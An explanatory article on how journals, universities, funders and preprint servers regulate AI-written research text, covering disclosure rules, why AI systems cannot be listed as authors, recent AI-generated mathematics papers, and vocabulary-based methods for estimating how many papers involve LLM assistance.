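# AI-written text in academic publishing: how journals, universities and research funders detect and regulate it

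## What counts as AI writing in research, and who makes the rules?

Researchers report their work to one another through academic publishing, mainly in journals and conference proceedings. Universities and funders also rely on these publications when deciding whom to hire, promote and pay. Until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, everyone involved could assume that a person had written the text. Researchers now use such tools to correct, translate and draft papers, theses and grant applications, and some have the tools write the entire text. Journals, universities and funders have responded with rules on what authors may do and what they must declare. These rules vary by organization, and many changed during 2026.

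ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text by predicting likely next words. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing until its predictions resemble what people write. To answer a request, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The result is usually fluent, because fluent prose is mostly likely words in a likely order, but it is less reliably true. On a well-covered subject the likely sentence is usually also the true one, and current systems can search the web before they answer. However, an LLM can also combine a surname, a year and a plausible journal title into a citation for an article that nobody wrote. This is called a hallucinated reference, and it reads as smoothly as a real one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose authorship criteria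 many journals follow, makes humans responsible for checking AI output because, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, that output can sound authoritative and still be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased".

### From spelling correction to whole papers

The phrase "AI writing" covers very different activities. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research tools, describes software ranging from grammar and citation helpers to systems that generate entire papers.

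| Use | What the researcher supplies | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "Pacients who recieved the drug returned less to hospital in the next thirty days." | "Patients who received the drug returned less to hospital in the next thirty days." |
| Polishing | The correctly spelled sentence | "Patients who received the drug had fewer hospital readmissions within thirty days." |
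| Translation | "Los pacientes que recibieron el fármaco volvieron menos al hospital en los treinta días siguientes." | "Patients who received the drug returned to hospital less often in the following thirty days." |
| Drafting from notes | "drug v placebo, back in hospital by day 30: 12% v 18%" | "The drug cut thirty-day readmissions by a third, from 18% to 12%, which suggests a protective effect." |
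| Writing a whole paper | "Write a paper on whether this drug keeps patients out of hospital." | The same claim, inside a full paper whose analysis, percentages and references also came from the software |

AI use in writing is usually divided into two categories. Text is AI-assisted if a person wrote the substance and an AI system edited, corrected, polished or translated it. Text is AI-generated if an AI system drafted it, even if a person revised it afterwards. This second category includes text drafted from a person's notes as well as whole papers.

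Definitions differ on whether a chatbot that turns a researcher's paragraph into a page is assisting or writing. *Project Rachel* (2025), a paper on whether an AI system can become a scholarly author, counts expanding an author's prose as assistance and keeps "AI-generated" for text with minimal human intervention. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, sorts AI use into nine classes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), including language refinement, translation, drafting, finding references and passing off AI output as original data. It is stricter about expansion than *Project Rachel*, classing a tool that "significantly" expands or rewrites a text with drafting.

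The extremes are easy to regulate, since few people object to spell-checkers or defend a paper whose data a chatbot made up. The uses in between are much harder to regulate, partly because polishing a sentence can change its meaning. In the table's polished sentence, four of the twelve words are new, and one of them changes the finding. A patient who comes to the emergency department and goes home the same evening has returned to hospital but has not been readmitted. The researcher had asked for better English, and a tired author could easily miss the change. The version drafted from notes adds an interpretation, the "protective effect", that is not in the notes.

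Any rule for cases in the middle therefore has to use words of degree. Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, introduced a framework with a traffic-light scheme on 10 September 2026. According to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026), the company now asks how an author used AI and with what risk, rather than whether the author used it at all. In Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, polishing the language with an LLM is green, meaning permitted. "Extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber, which calls for caution, human checking and disclosure. The author has to judge where polishing becomes extensive copy editing. A second test is whether the AI introduced new intellectual content. By that test, the "readmissions" sentence arguably belongs in amber, though the author would have considered it green.

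The rules on what authors should declare also change. In March 2026, Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* still exempted AI-assisted copy editing from declaration, but the current guidance asks authors to declare it.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades each segment of a text by how it was produced, from G0 (no generative AI) through G1 (completion of the author's text), G2 (a simple prompt), G3 (a detailed prompt) and G4 (a conversation) to G5 (a designed pipeline of several steps). These grades are more precise than "assisted" or "generated", but a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean less human thought. Someone who argues with a chatbot over forty messages about what the trial results mean has probably put more thought into the paragraph than someone who typed a one-line prompt, but the paragraph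 gets a higher grade. An editor sees only the finished text, and any of these processes can produce the same sentence.

Some journals refuse all AI help with writing rather than police which uses are acceptable. Zhong Yuhao (钟煜豪, 2026), in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*, reported on several Chinese journals that reject even AI polishing. One of them, *Wutaishan Yanjiu*, also named translation in its notice of 15 October 2026. This rule is simpler, but it disadvantages people who write in a second language. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* identifies those authors as the ones AI tools help most. It treats AI spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable and leaves content generation to be weighed "in the context of the work".

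### Who has power over a paper

Before a drug trial starts, the researcher applies to a funder, which writes the rules for applications and decides who gets the money. The researcher's university can investigate misconduct, discipline its staff, and refuse or revoke a degree. In the United States, federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, doing, reviewing or reporting research. The definition covers grant applications as well as papers, but it does not explicitly mention undisclosed AI help.

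Once the researcher has results, they may post the manuscript on a preprint server, a website that makes papers public before other researchers have reviewed them. The largest in physics, mathematics and computer science is arXiv. Its moderators do not review papers as a journal does, but they can reject a submission and suspend the person who sent it.

At a journal, the editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it immediately (desk rejection). If the editor sees promise, two or three researchers in the same field assess the work (peer review) and recommend a decision to the editor, who has the final say. In computer science, conferences do much of this work. They publish the papers presented there, and their programme chairs act as editors.

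Journal rules limit how reviewers can investigate a suspicion that AI wrote a manuscript. ICMJE asks editors and reviewers not to put manuscripts into AI systems that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors agree. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* went further on 7 October 2026, forbidding referees and editors to share any part of a manuscript with AI, "including Pangram" (BJPS 2026). Pangram is a detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a document, so a BJPS referee who suspects that a chatbot wrote a manuscript is not allowed to check it with Pangram.

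A publisher may own hundreds of journals and write one AI policy for all of them, as Springer Nature does. Individual journals often add their own policies and keep revising them. Routledge (2026), for example, announced PLOS Medicine's latest changes on 2 December 2026 in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) have influence, but neither can accept or reject a paper. ICMJE is a small group of medical editors who publish recommendations, to which they added a section on AI in January 2026. COPE is a membership body that advises journals and publishers on misconduct and authorship. In August 2025, it issued guidance on the criteria that journals must meet to join.

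In *From policing authors to stewarding science*, Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared the AI policies of eleven medical journals and found that many deferred to ICMJE or COPE instead of writing their own rules. They found little explicit AI policy for two Brazilian journals and inferred that the editors relied on this outside guidance. A journal can adopt a principle from ICMJE without telling authors what happens if they break it. Six of the eleven journals named a consequence or a procedure. The team picked the journals by hand, so these proportions can't be generalized to academic publishing as a whole.

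A journal can retract a paper, or formally withdraw it, after publication. The publisher can investigate and advise, but under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) the editor makes the final decision, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. COPE says the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors, though most authors probably experience it as punishment. The 2025 version lists "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE also tells editors not to delay a retraction notice until a university finishes its own investigation.

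Readers have no formal role in this process, but they sometimes start it. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts from the airways of a man who had inhaled forest-fire smoke. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that its authors had used an AI tool to reposition the ruler in the picture, which made the scale implausible, and had not told the journal. The image passed peer review, but a reader then pointed out the ruler on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and the journal retracted the item at the authors' request.

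### Four complaints that people run together

Another journal in Zhong's report, *Qingnian Xuebao*, stopped accepting manuscripts that AI had helped to write or polish. Its editors said that submissions with traces of AI had clearly increased, that most authors had not mentioned using it, and that some of the content was invented. They also argued that such articles do not fully express the author's own thinking, because a view cannot be separated from its wording. In the same notice, they conceded that they could not reliably tell which manuscripts broke the ban.

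Disclosure rules address the complaint that authors conceal AI's help. ICMJE asks authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. The computer scientist William Kretschmer, who wants mathematics journals to require detailed disclosure, opens his own essay, *On AI Disclosures* (2026), with a statement of this kind. He lists a chatbot's help with finding and checking facts, recalling words and assembling the bibliography, and declares that all of the writing is human. Such rules depend on authors knowing what to declare, and many don't. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers in which 74% were unclear about what to declare. One respondent admitted to making AI use undetectable, more out of this confusion than to deceive.

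A hallucinated reference is just as useless in a paper that discloses its use of AI. False content calls for a rule that makes authors responsible for every line, whoever or whatever wrote it, and penalizes those who didn't check. arXiv has such a rule. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked LLM output, such as citations of papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Nobody needs a detector to apply the rule, since anyone can look up a reference. But it only catches carelessness, and would miss the "protective effect" in the drug trial, which leaves no such trace.

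The two complaints are easy to confuse because the same paper often provokes both. The journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published an article whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". According to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, the journal retracted the article for suspected undisclosed AI use and for duplicated text and images. The leftover chatbot text made the paper notorious and was evidence of concealment and carelessness, but it did not show that the results were wrong.

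An author can get unearned credit for a paper even if it is accurate and its use of AI is fully disclosed. This matters most when the writing is supposed to demonstrate something about the writer, as in a doctoral thesis. The rules that address this concern govern authorship, including barring AI systems from the list of authors, and specify which parts of the work a person must do. How strict they should be depends on what a field thinks writing is for. Readers of a drug trial want to know whether the drug works, and they lose nothing if software correctly fixed the English. BJPS, by contrast, sees philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding and not just at producing truths. If working out the sentences is part of the philosophy, an author who delegates them has skipped some of the work. This argument is much weaker for the methods section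 of a chemistry paper.

The remaining problem is the volume of submissions. Kretschmer's essay belongs to a series whose premise is that AI has made papers easy to produce while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. Ten thousand accurate, original and properly disclosed manuscripts would still need ten thousand sets of reviewers. Only limits on who may submit, or how much, address this directly. First-time contributors to arXiv need an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. After a one-year ban, an author must get each later paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Unlike the ban, which applies to people who did something wrong, the endorsement rule applies to every newcomer, including careful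 researchers who have never used a chatbot and know nobody in the field.

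## Why can an AI system not be named as an author?

Publishers' first rules about ChatGPT dealt with who could be listed as an author. Stokel-Walker's news report *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, printed in *Nature* on 26 January 2023, identified at least four papers and preprints that credited a chatbot as an author. One was a preprint on medical education, posted in December 2022 on the medical preprint server medRxiv, that listed ChatGPT among its twelve authors. *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial by the health-technology researcher Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT. The journal's editor called the credit an oversight and promised to correct it. Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, shared a byline with ChatGPT in *Oncoscience* and said his company had already published more than 80 papers produced by generative AI tools.

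The other case predates ChatGPT. In June 2022, the neurobiologist Almira Osmanovic Thunström and a colleague posted a paper that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had written about itself, and they listed GPT-3 as first author. According to Social Science Space's *Should ChatGPT be listed as an academic author* (2023), they struggled to supply a phone number and email address for GPT-3, and had to ask the model whether it had conflicts of interest. One journal rejected the paper after review. A second accepted it after Osmanovic Thunström rewrote it for the reviewers, and GPT-3 remained on the byline.

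The World Association of Medical Editors ruled out chatbot authors on 20 January 2023, and *Nature* did the same a few days later. In the editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (*Science*, 2023), editor-in-chief Holden Thorp banned both AI-generated text and AI authors. Authors at the *Science* journals already certified that their work was original, and Thorp considered text from ChatGPT to be plagiarized from ChatGPT. *Science* later allowed such text with disclosure but kept the ban on AI authors. COPE (2023) also ruled out AI authors on 13 February, and ICMJE added the same rule to its recommendations in May.

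Some observers thought this was the wrong priority. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic publishers are missing the point on ChatGPT* (2023) suggested that at least some of the chatbot bylines were attempts to test the limits of authorship. It argued that researchers are reluctant to share credit even with colleagues, and even less willing to share it with a chatbot, so publishers were "answering a question that few were asking" while avoiding the question of how authors could use these tools to write.

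The rule has lasted and in places become stricter. Yue Huairang (岳怀让, 2026) reported in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* that the Chinese journal *Zhiye Jishu Jiaoyu* announced new rules on 30 July 2026. The rules forbid listing AI tools as author, co-author, corresponding author or any other kind of contributor. Authors must be natural persons who contributed substantially and can answer for the content.

### The argument from accountability

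ICMJE's authorship criteria are older than chatbots. An author has to meet all four, and contributors who meet fewer belong in the acknowledgements.

| ICMJE criterion | Can an AI system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes |
| Drafting the work, or revising it critically for important intellectual content | Yes |
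| Giving final approval to the version for publication | It can produce the words, but journals don't accept them as consent |
| Agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity get investigated and resolved | Journals say no |

Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity manager in the UK, told Stokel-Walker in 2023 that a tool like ChatGPT might be able to make a "significant scholarly contribution". That was a generous view of ChatGPT at the time, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Hodgkinson objected to naming such a tool as an author because an author must also be able to agree to be one and take responsibility for at least their own part of the study.

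Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, pointed out that software cannot agree to the server's terms of use or give arXiv the right to distribute a paper. GPT-3's co-authors did ask for its consent and got an answer, but an LLM's answer depends on how the question is worded and can change when the question is asked again. Someone who agrees to be an author also makes a promise about the future, which colleagues can hold them to. They cannot hold GPT-3 to such a promise because OpenAI shut down the original models in January 2024.

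COPE adds that AI tools, as non-legal entities, cannot declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. This is true but probably the weakest part of the case against AI authorship, because someone else could handle these tasks. A model's most obvious conflict of interest is its developer's commercial interest in looking good, which the developer can declare.

Accountability is harder to hand over to an AI system. If a reader finds an impossible number in a drug trial, somebody has to find the records, explain the calculation and correct the paper. An AI system could help with the explanation, but a new session may start with no memory of the work, and its account could be plausible without being true. An author who invents data can lose a job, a grant or a reputation, and co-authors check each other's work partly because they fear this. An AI system has none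 of these to lose, so a penalty such as a year's suspension from arXiv would not deter it. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Stokel-Walker that authorship carries accountability, which nobody can effectively apply to an LLM.

Journals name co-authors who died before publication, even though these people, like AI systems, can't approve a final version or answer questions. They chose to risk their reputations on the work while they were alive, and the surviving authors usually know what they did and can explain it. This exception is hard to extend to an AI system, which was never accountable for the work.

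Thorp had another reason, which doesn't depend on what software can do. He described the scientific record as a record of people struggling with important questions, using machines as tools. Making developers legally liable for their models' papers might satisfy someone worried only about accountability, but it would not satisfy Thorp, who thought the product has to come from human minds, much as BJPS holds for philosophy.

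### Ghostwriters and guarantors

Authorship also assigns credit, which the rule makes awkward when an AI system generates the text. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposed a website where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute AI-generated proofs. He imagines someone who asks an AI system to work on an open problem and, after hundreds or thousands of prompts, gets an argument that appears to prove a new theorem. The person chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument. The system generated the mathematical text, but under COPE's rule only the person can be an author.

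Leaving an AI system that wrote part of a paper off the author list looks a lot like ghostwriting. Drug companies have paid professional writers to draft favourable papers and then found academics to sign them. Medical editors condemn the practice because readers can't tell who shaped the paper or in whose interest. ICMJE also warns against using its authorship criteria to exclude colleagues who contributed substantially by denying them the chance to draft or approve the paper. A critic could say that journals exclude AI systems in the same way, by setting a criterion that no such system can ever meet.

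Ghostwriting mainly harms readers and anyone competing for a job against the academic who signed, rather than the ghostwriter, who gets paid. The comparison with ghostwriting can therefore still apply even if current AI systems gain nothing from credit and lose nothing without it, which may well be the case. COPE protects readers by requiring authors to state which tool they used and how. Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, told Stokel-Walker that the formal role of author differs from the more general notion of an author as the writer of a document. On that view, academics can truthfully disclose that a chatbot wrote their paper without listing it as an author.

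Disclosure helps competing job candidates less, because a hiring committee that counts papers may never read the methods sections. A journal could compromise by listing the AI system's share of the work beside each person's, but *Zhiye Jishu Jiaoyu* appears to rule this out too, since it bars AI from signing as a contributor of any kind.

Other critics agree that authors must be accountable but doubt that the people on the byline are. Someone who typed a prompt and got back a forty-page analysis may not be able to defend it. Under ICMJE's wording, an author promises to see that questions get investigated, which doesn't require having done all the work. Clinicians already sign papers whose statistics they could not reproduce, but they can question the statistician, who is usually a co-author with a reputation of their own. They have no such colleague to question if the statistics came from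 a chatbot.

Defenders of the rule can answer that people are able to check work they didn't do. Even GenRxiv, a preprint archive for AI-generated research, relies on this and accepts only humans as authors. They must have an ORCID iD (a permanent identifier for researchers) and must have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy, but they don't have to say what the AI did.

Such a promise is less reliable when the work is harder to check. Looking up forty references might take an afternoon, but reproducing a complicated data analysis can take as long as doing it in the first place, so the AI ends up saving no time. Authors are then tempted to skim, and nobody can tell from a signature whether they did.

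### AI systems as authors since 2025

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as first author, with people as co-authors. It also used AI systems as reviewers. The organisers, led by James Zou of Stanford University, reasoned that researchers have a motive to play down AI's role when journals forbid AI authors, and that requiring AI authors would give a more honest picture of that role. Authors had to report how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. It was a weak test of the accountability argument, because the human co-authors could still answer questions.

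AI companies have since begun to publish mathematics that their models wrote. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a paper by an unreleased research version of its model Claude. The paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and raised the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* likewise described the paper as written by Claude. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied and validated the paper.

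This kind of checking is feasible for one paper at a time. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, all generated by an internal model, according to MathHelm (2026), a new forum where mathematicians can discuss such papers. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its appeal to a science that "centers human understanding" is close to Thorp's position and would apply even if every proof were correct.

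The clearest challenge to the rule came on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic released a five-page paper with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving its points. The problem was whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional (separable, complex) Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

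Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts who did what, based on a note at the end of the paper. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

By ICMJE's criteria, this paper arguably has no author. Claude contributed the substance and the draft but can't be accountable. The researchers can approve the text and answer for it, but confirming a finished proof is not obviously a substantial contribution to its conception or analysis. ICMJE wrote its criteria for medicine, and mathematicians don't have to follow them. But they would still have to choose between crediting people with a famous result they didn't find and using a byline that names nobody who can answer for the paper. Anthropic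 chose the second option, though it does much of what an accountable author would do: it hosts the files, has put them under an open-source licence and can correct them.

An earlier attempt at the same problem shows what accountable authors do when they are wrong. In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days, a gap in the argument came to light that they couldn't close, so they withdrew the paper and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. Claude could write the same promise, but it would not bind the next version of the model, as a promise from Anthropic could.

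In mathematics, computer checking can also partly substitute for a trustworthy author. Anthropic published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the previous ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. Readers therefore don't have to trust Claude or Anthropic about the logic.

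A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean files is the one in the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine checks this, as Anthropic acknowledges in its files, and that the two versions differ slightly, for example by a factor of two in a final estimate. Go Check Yourself worked through the definitions and found that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem. Lean also can't judge whether a paper credits earlier work fairly. Claude's construction builds on one from an OpenAI result in October, and the paper credits that result, but a proof checker would have accepted the theorem without the credit. Drug trials have no equivalent of Lean, so readers depend far more on the people who sign the paper.

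### Where such a paper can appear

Anthropic posted the paper on GitHub, a website for sharing code. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) directs readers to a copy on Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Hexagon does not peer-review papers. It screens each deposit automatically, with an additional check by a human moderator during the current trial phase, and warns that acceptance is not a judgement of correctness, quality or novelty. In November 2026, its front page listed works as "contributed by" a named person, with labels such as "primarily human-written text" and "human understanding: all parts". Readers normally assume that the people named in a byline submitted, wrote and understood the paper, but Hexagon reports each of these separately.

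arXiv keeps them together. Its policy tells authors not to list generative AI tools as authors, and The Aperiodical quotes its principle that authors are fully responsible for a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated". As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, restated in October, authors may use AI as a tool in support of their research. An Anthropic researcher could therefore put the proof on arXiv, but only by signing it.

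arXiv also has a practical reason to insist on people. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and on 1 October it tightened its limit on how much each submitter can post. Such a limit would achieve little if the submitter were a program that anyone could copy.

The American Mathematical Society's policy has no special rule for proofs like Claude's. *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's February 2023 statement, which says that AI tools cannot be authors. Journal review of Claude's paper was still pending on 6 December, according to Go Check Yourself. A journal that follows COPE could accept the proof but could not list Claude as the author, so Anthropic's researchers would have to put their names to a discovery they didn't make, or the editors would have to grant an exception.

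A person could also write a separate paper about the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a self-contained walkthrough of Claude's construction on Hexagon. Badea can take responsibility for the whole explanation without claiming to have found the operator, and neither COPE's rule nor arXiv's prohibits such a paper.

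## How much academic writing involves AI, and how is that measured?

Papers that AI helped to write usually list only human authors. Researchers can still estimate how common such papers are by measuring how often words appear across a large collection of papers. By one recent estimate, about a fifth of biomedical papers showed signs of AI use in 2023, and nearly nine in ten did by December 2025. These signs can come from editing as well as drafting, so the figures don't show how many papers AI wrote.

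Word counts can help measure AI use because LLMs overuse certain words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) tracked twelve of these words in six scholarly databases and found that the use of "delve" had increased by 1,500% and "underscore" by 1,000%. The words aren't specific to any subject, so new research topics can't explain the rise.

A word like "delve" doesn't prove that a particular paper involved AI. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) state in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that they used no LLM to write the paper, yet they end by hoping that others will "meticulously delve" into the subject, presumably as a joke. A single use like this has a negligible effect on a count across a million abstracts, and abstracts from earlier years show how often people used the word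 before ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore estimate the share of a corpus that involved AI, but they can't identify the individual papers or use the estimate to accuse anyone.

### The mixture model

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed one such method to study peer reviews. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, then applied it to papers. They treat a collection as a mixture of two kinds of text:

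observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.8% of sentences in new papers, its rate in the new papers is 0.8 points above the human rate. Text written entirely by AI would be 4 points above it, so α = 0.8/4 = 20%. In 1,000 sentences from these papers, the word would then appear in 8 of the 800 human sentences and 10 of the 200 AI ones, for a total of 18, or 1.8%.

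Liang and colleagues use the whole vocabulary, because the frequency of a single word can change for other reasons. For every sentence x, they calculate how probable its words would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if an AI system had, Q(x). For any proposed α, the probability of the sentence is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). They multiply these probabilities over all the sentences and choose the α that gives the largest product, a method called maximum likelihood. With only one word, it gives the same 20% as the arithmetic above. A sentence containing "pivotal" and "showcasing" raises the estimate, while a sentence that a person and an LLM are equally likely to write has no effect.

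Human word frequencies are easy to get, because papers from 2020 predate ChatGPT. AI word frequencies are harder to get, because an LLM given only a title will invent results and write text that doesn't resemble a real paper. Liang and colleagues instead had an LLM reduce real paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. To test the method, they mixed known amounts of AI text, up to 25%, into papers from 2022 that predated ChatGPT. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

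The study covered 1.1 million papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 15 *Nature* journals, dated January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts involved AI, compared with 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in the *Nature* journals and 7.7% in mathematics. A few percentage points of each estimate are probably false positives, because the method also produced estimates of 2.4% to 3.4% for November 2022, when ChatGPT was available only on the last day of the month. In biology, the estimates were higher for China and continental Europe than for North America and the UK. Later estimates are much higher overall.

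The method's accuracy depends on its sample of AI text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, note that two teams using mixture models arrived at estimates of 18% and 35% for computer-science abstracts from early 2024. They attribute the difference to the prompts and models each team used to generate its AI text. The sample also becomes outdated as new models are released. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to generate its sample, and so did Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, who studied grant proposals up to 2025. By then, many applicants were probably using newer models that produce different wording.

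### Excess vocabulary

Kobak and colleagues used a method that does not require a sample of AI text. They compared how often words appeared with the frequency expected from earlier years, using 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They borrowed the method from studies of excess mortality, which estimated the toll of COVID-19 by making the same comparison with deaths.

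For each word, the researchers measured the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and assumed that any increase would continue at the same pace. A word found in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 would be expected to reach 13% in 2024. If it reached 18%, the surplus would be 5 points. If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, they kept its expected frequency at the 2022 level, which makes the surplus smaller and the estimate more cautious. The word "potential" had a surplus of 5.2 points in 2024, which suggests that AI had processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

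This is a lower bound because much AI text adds nothing to the surplus. Some abstracts processed by an LLM don't contain the word "potential", and others would have contained it anyway. In the mixture model, the surplus equals α multiplied by the difference between the AI rate and the human rate. That difference is always less than 100 points, so the surplus is smaller than α. For the word in the earlier example, the surplus is only 0.8 points, although AI produced 20% of the sentences. The mixture model can recover the 20% because it includes an estimate of how often AI uses the word. Kobak and colleagues don't have that estimate, so they can only report a minimum.

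They raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rare words gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "within", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

The bound could still be too high if something other than AI had made these words popular, but earlier surges were in nouns that named what scientists were studying, such as "Ebola" in 2015, "zika" in 2017 and "pandemic" in 2020. The 2024 surplus consisted almost entirely of style words, two-thirds of them verbs, and was about twice as large as the surplus from four COVID-related words in 2021.

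The lower bound on LLM use was around 5% for the UK and Australia and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and reached 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues warn that actual use may differ less than these figures suggest. Native speakers may use LLMs just as much but notice that "delves" sounds odd and delete it, so their papers aren't counted. The researchers suspect that true use was closer to the highest bounds, where authors had done least to hide it.

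### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, found a way to turn the lower bound into an estimate of actual use. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%, a surplus of 17 percentage points. AI can't add to the surplus in the 33% of abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, so the 17 points are divided by the remaining 67%, which gives 25%. This would be the exact share of AI-assisted abstracts if every one of them contained "these". To get close to that condition, the team used a long list of words, so that nearly every text an LLM had worked on would contain at least one. In a simulation with known answers, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

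Kobak's team applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, which holds full texts as well as abstracts. According to Wang Fang (王方, 2026) in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, the results were so high that Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake. Estimates of the share of papers with signs of AI assistance in 2025, grouped by first author's country, ranged from 85% in South Korea and 82% in China to 39% in the United States and 28% in the UK.

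In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler compared the rate of AI-favoured words in papers from Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLOS before and after ChatGPT's release. Lower-ranked institutions and young for-profit publishers had higher rates than their competitors. Holzwarth and colleagues think this method underestimates AI use, because it assumes that human and AI texts never use the words at the same rate.

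Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, extended the record to June 2026 with 207,111 astronomy papers. They counted AI-favoured words relative to each paper's length. To find out how much using an LLM raises that rate, they looked at 392 papers whose authors state that they used one.

The table compares these results with two earlier word counts across all fields, from Gray's *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024) and *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025). Every row gives a share of papers or abstracts, whereas the figures from Liang and colleagues are shares of sentences.

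| Source and texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, all fields | at least 1% | – | – | – |
| Gray, all fields, full texts | – | over 10% | – | – |
| Kobak and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | – | at least 13.5% | – | – |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, biomedical full texts | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
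| Siler, full texts from four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% | – |
| Saad and Ting, astronomy full texts | – | 20% | 54% | 87% (January to June 2026) |

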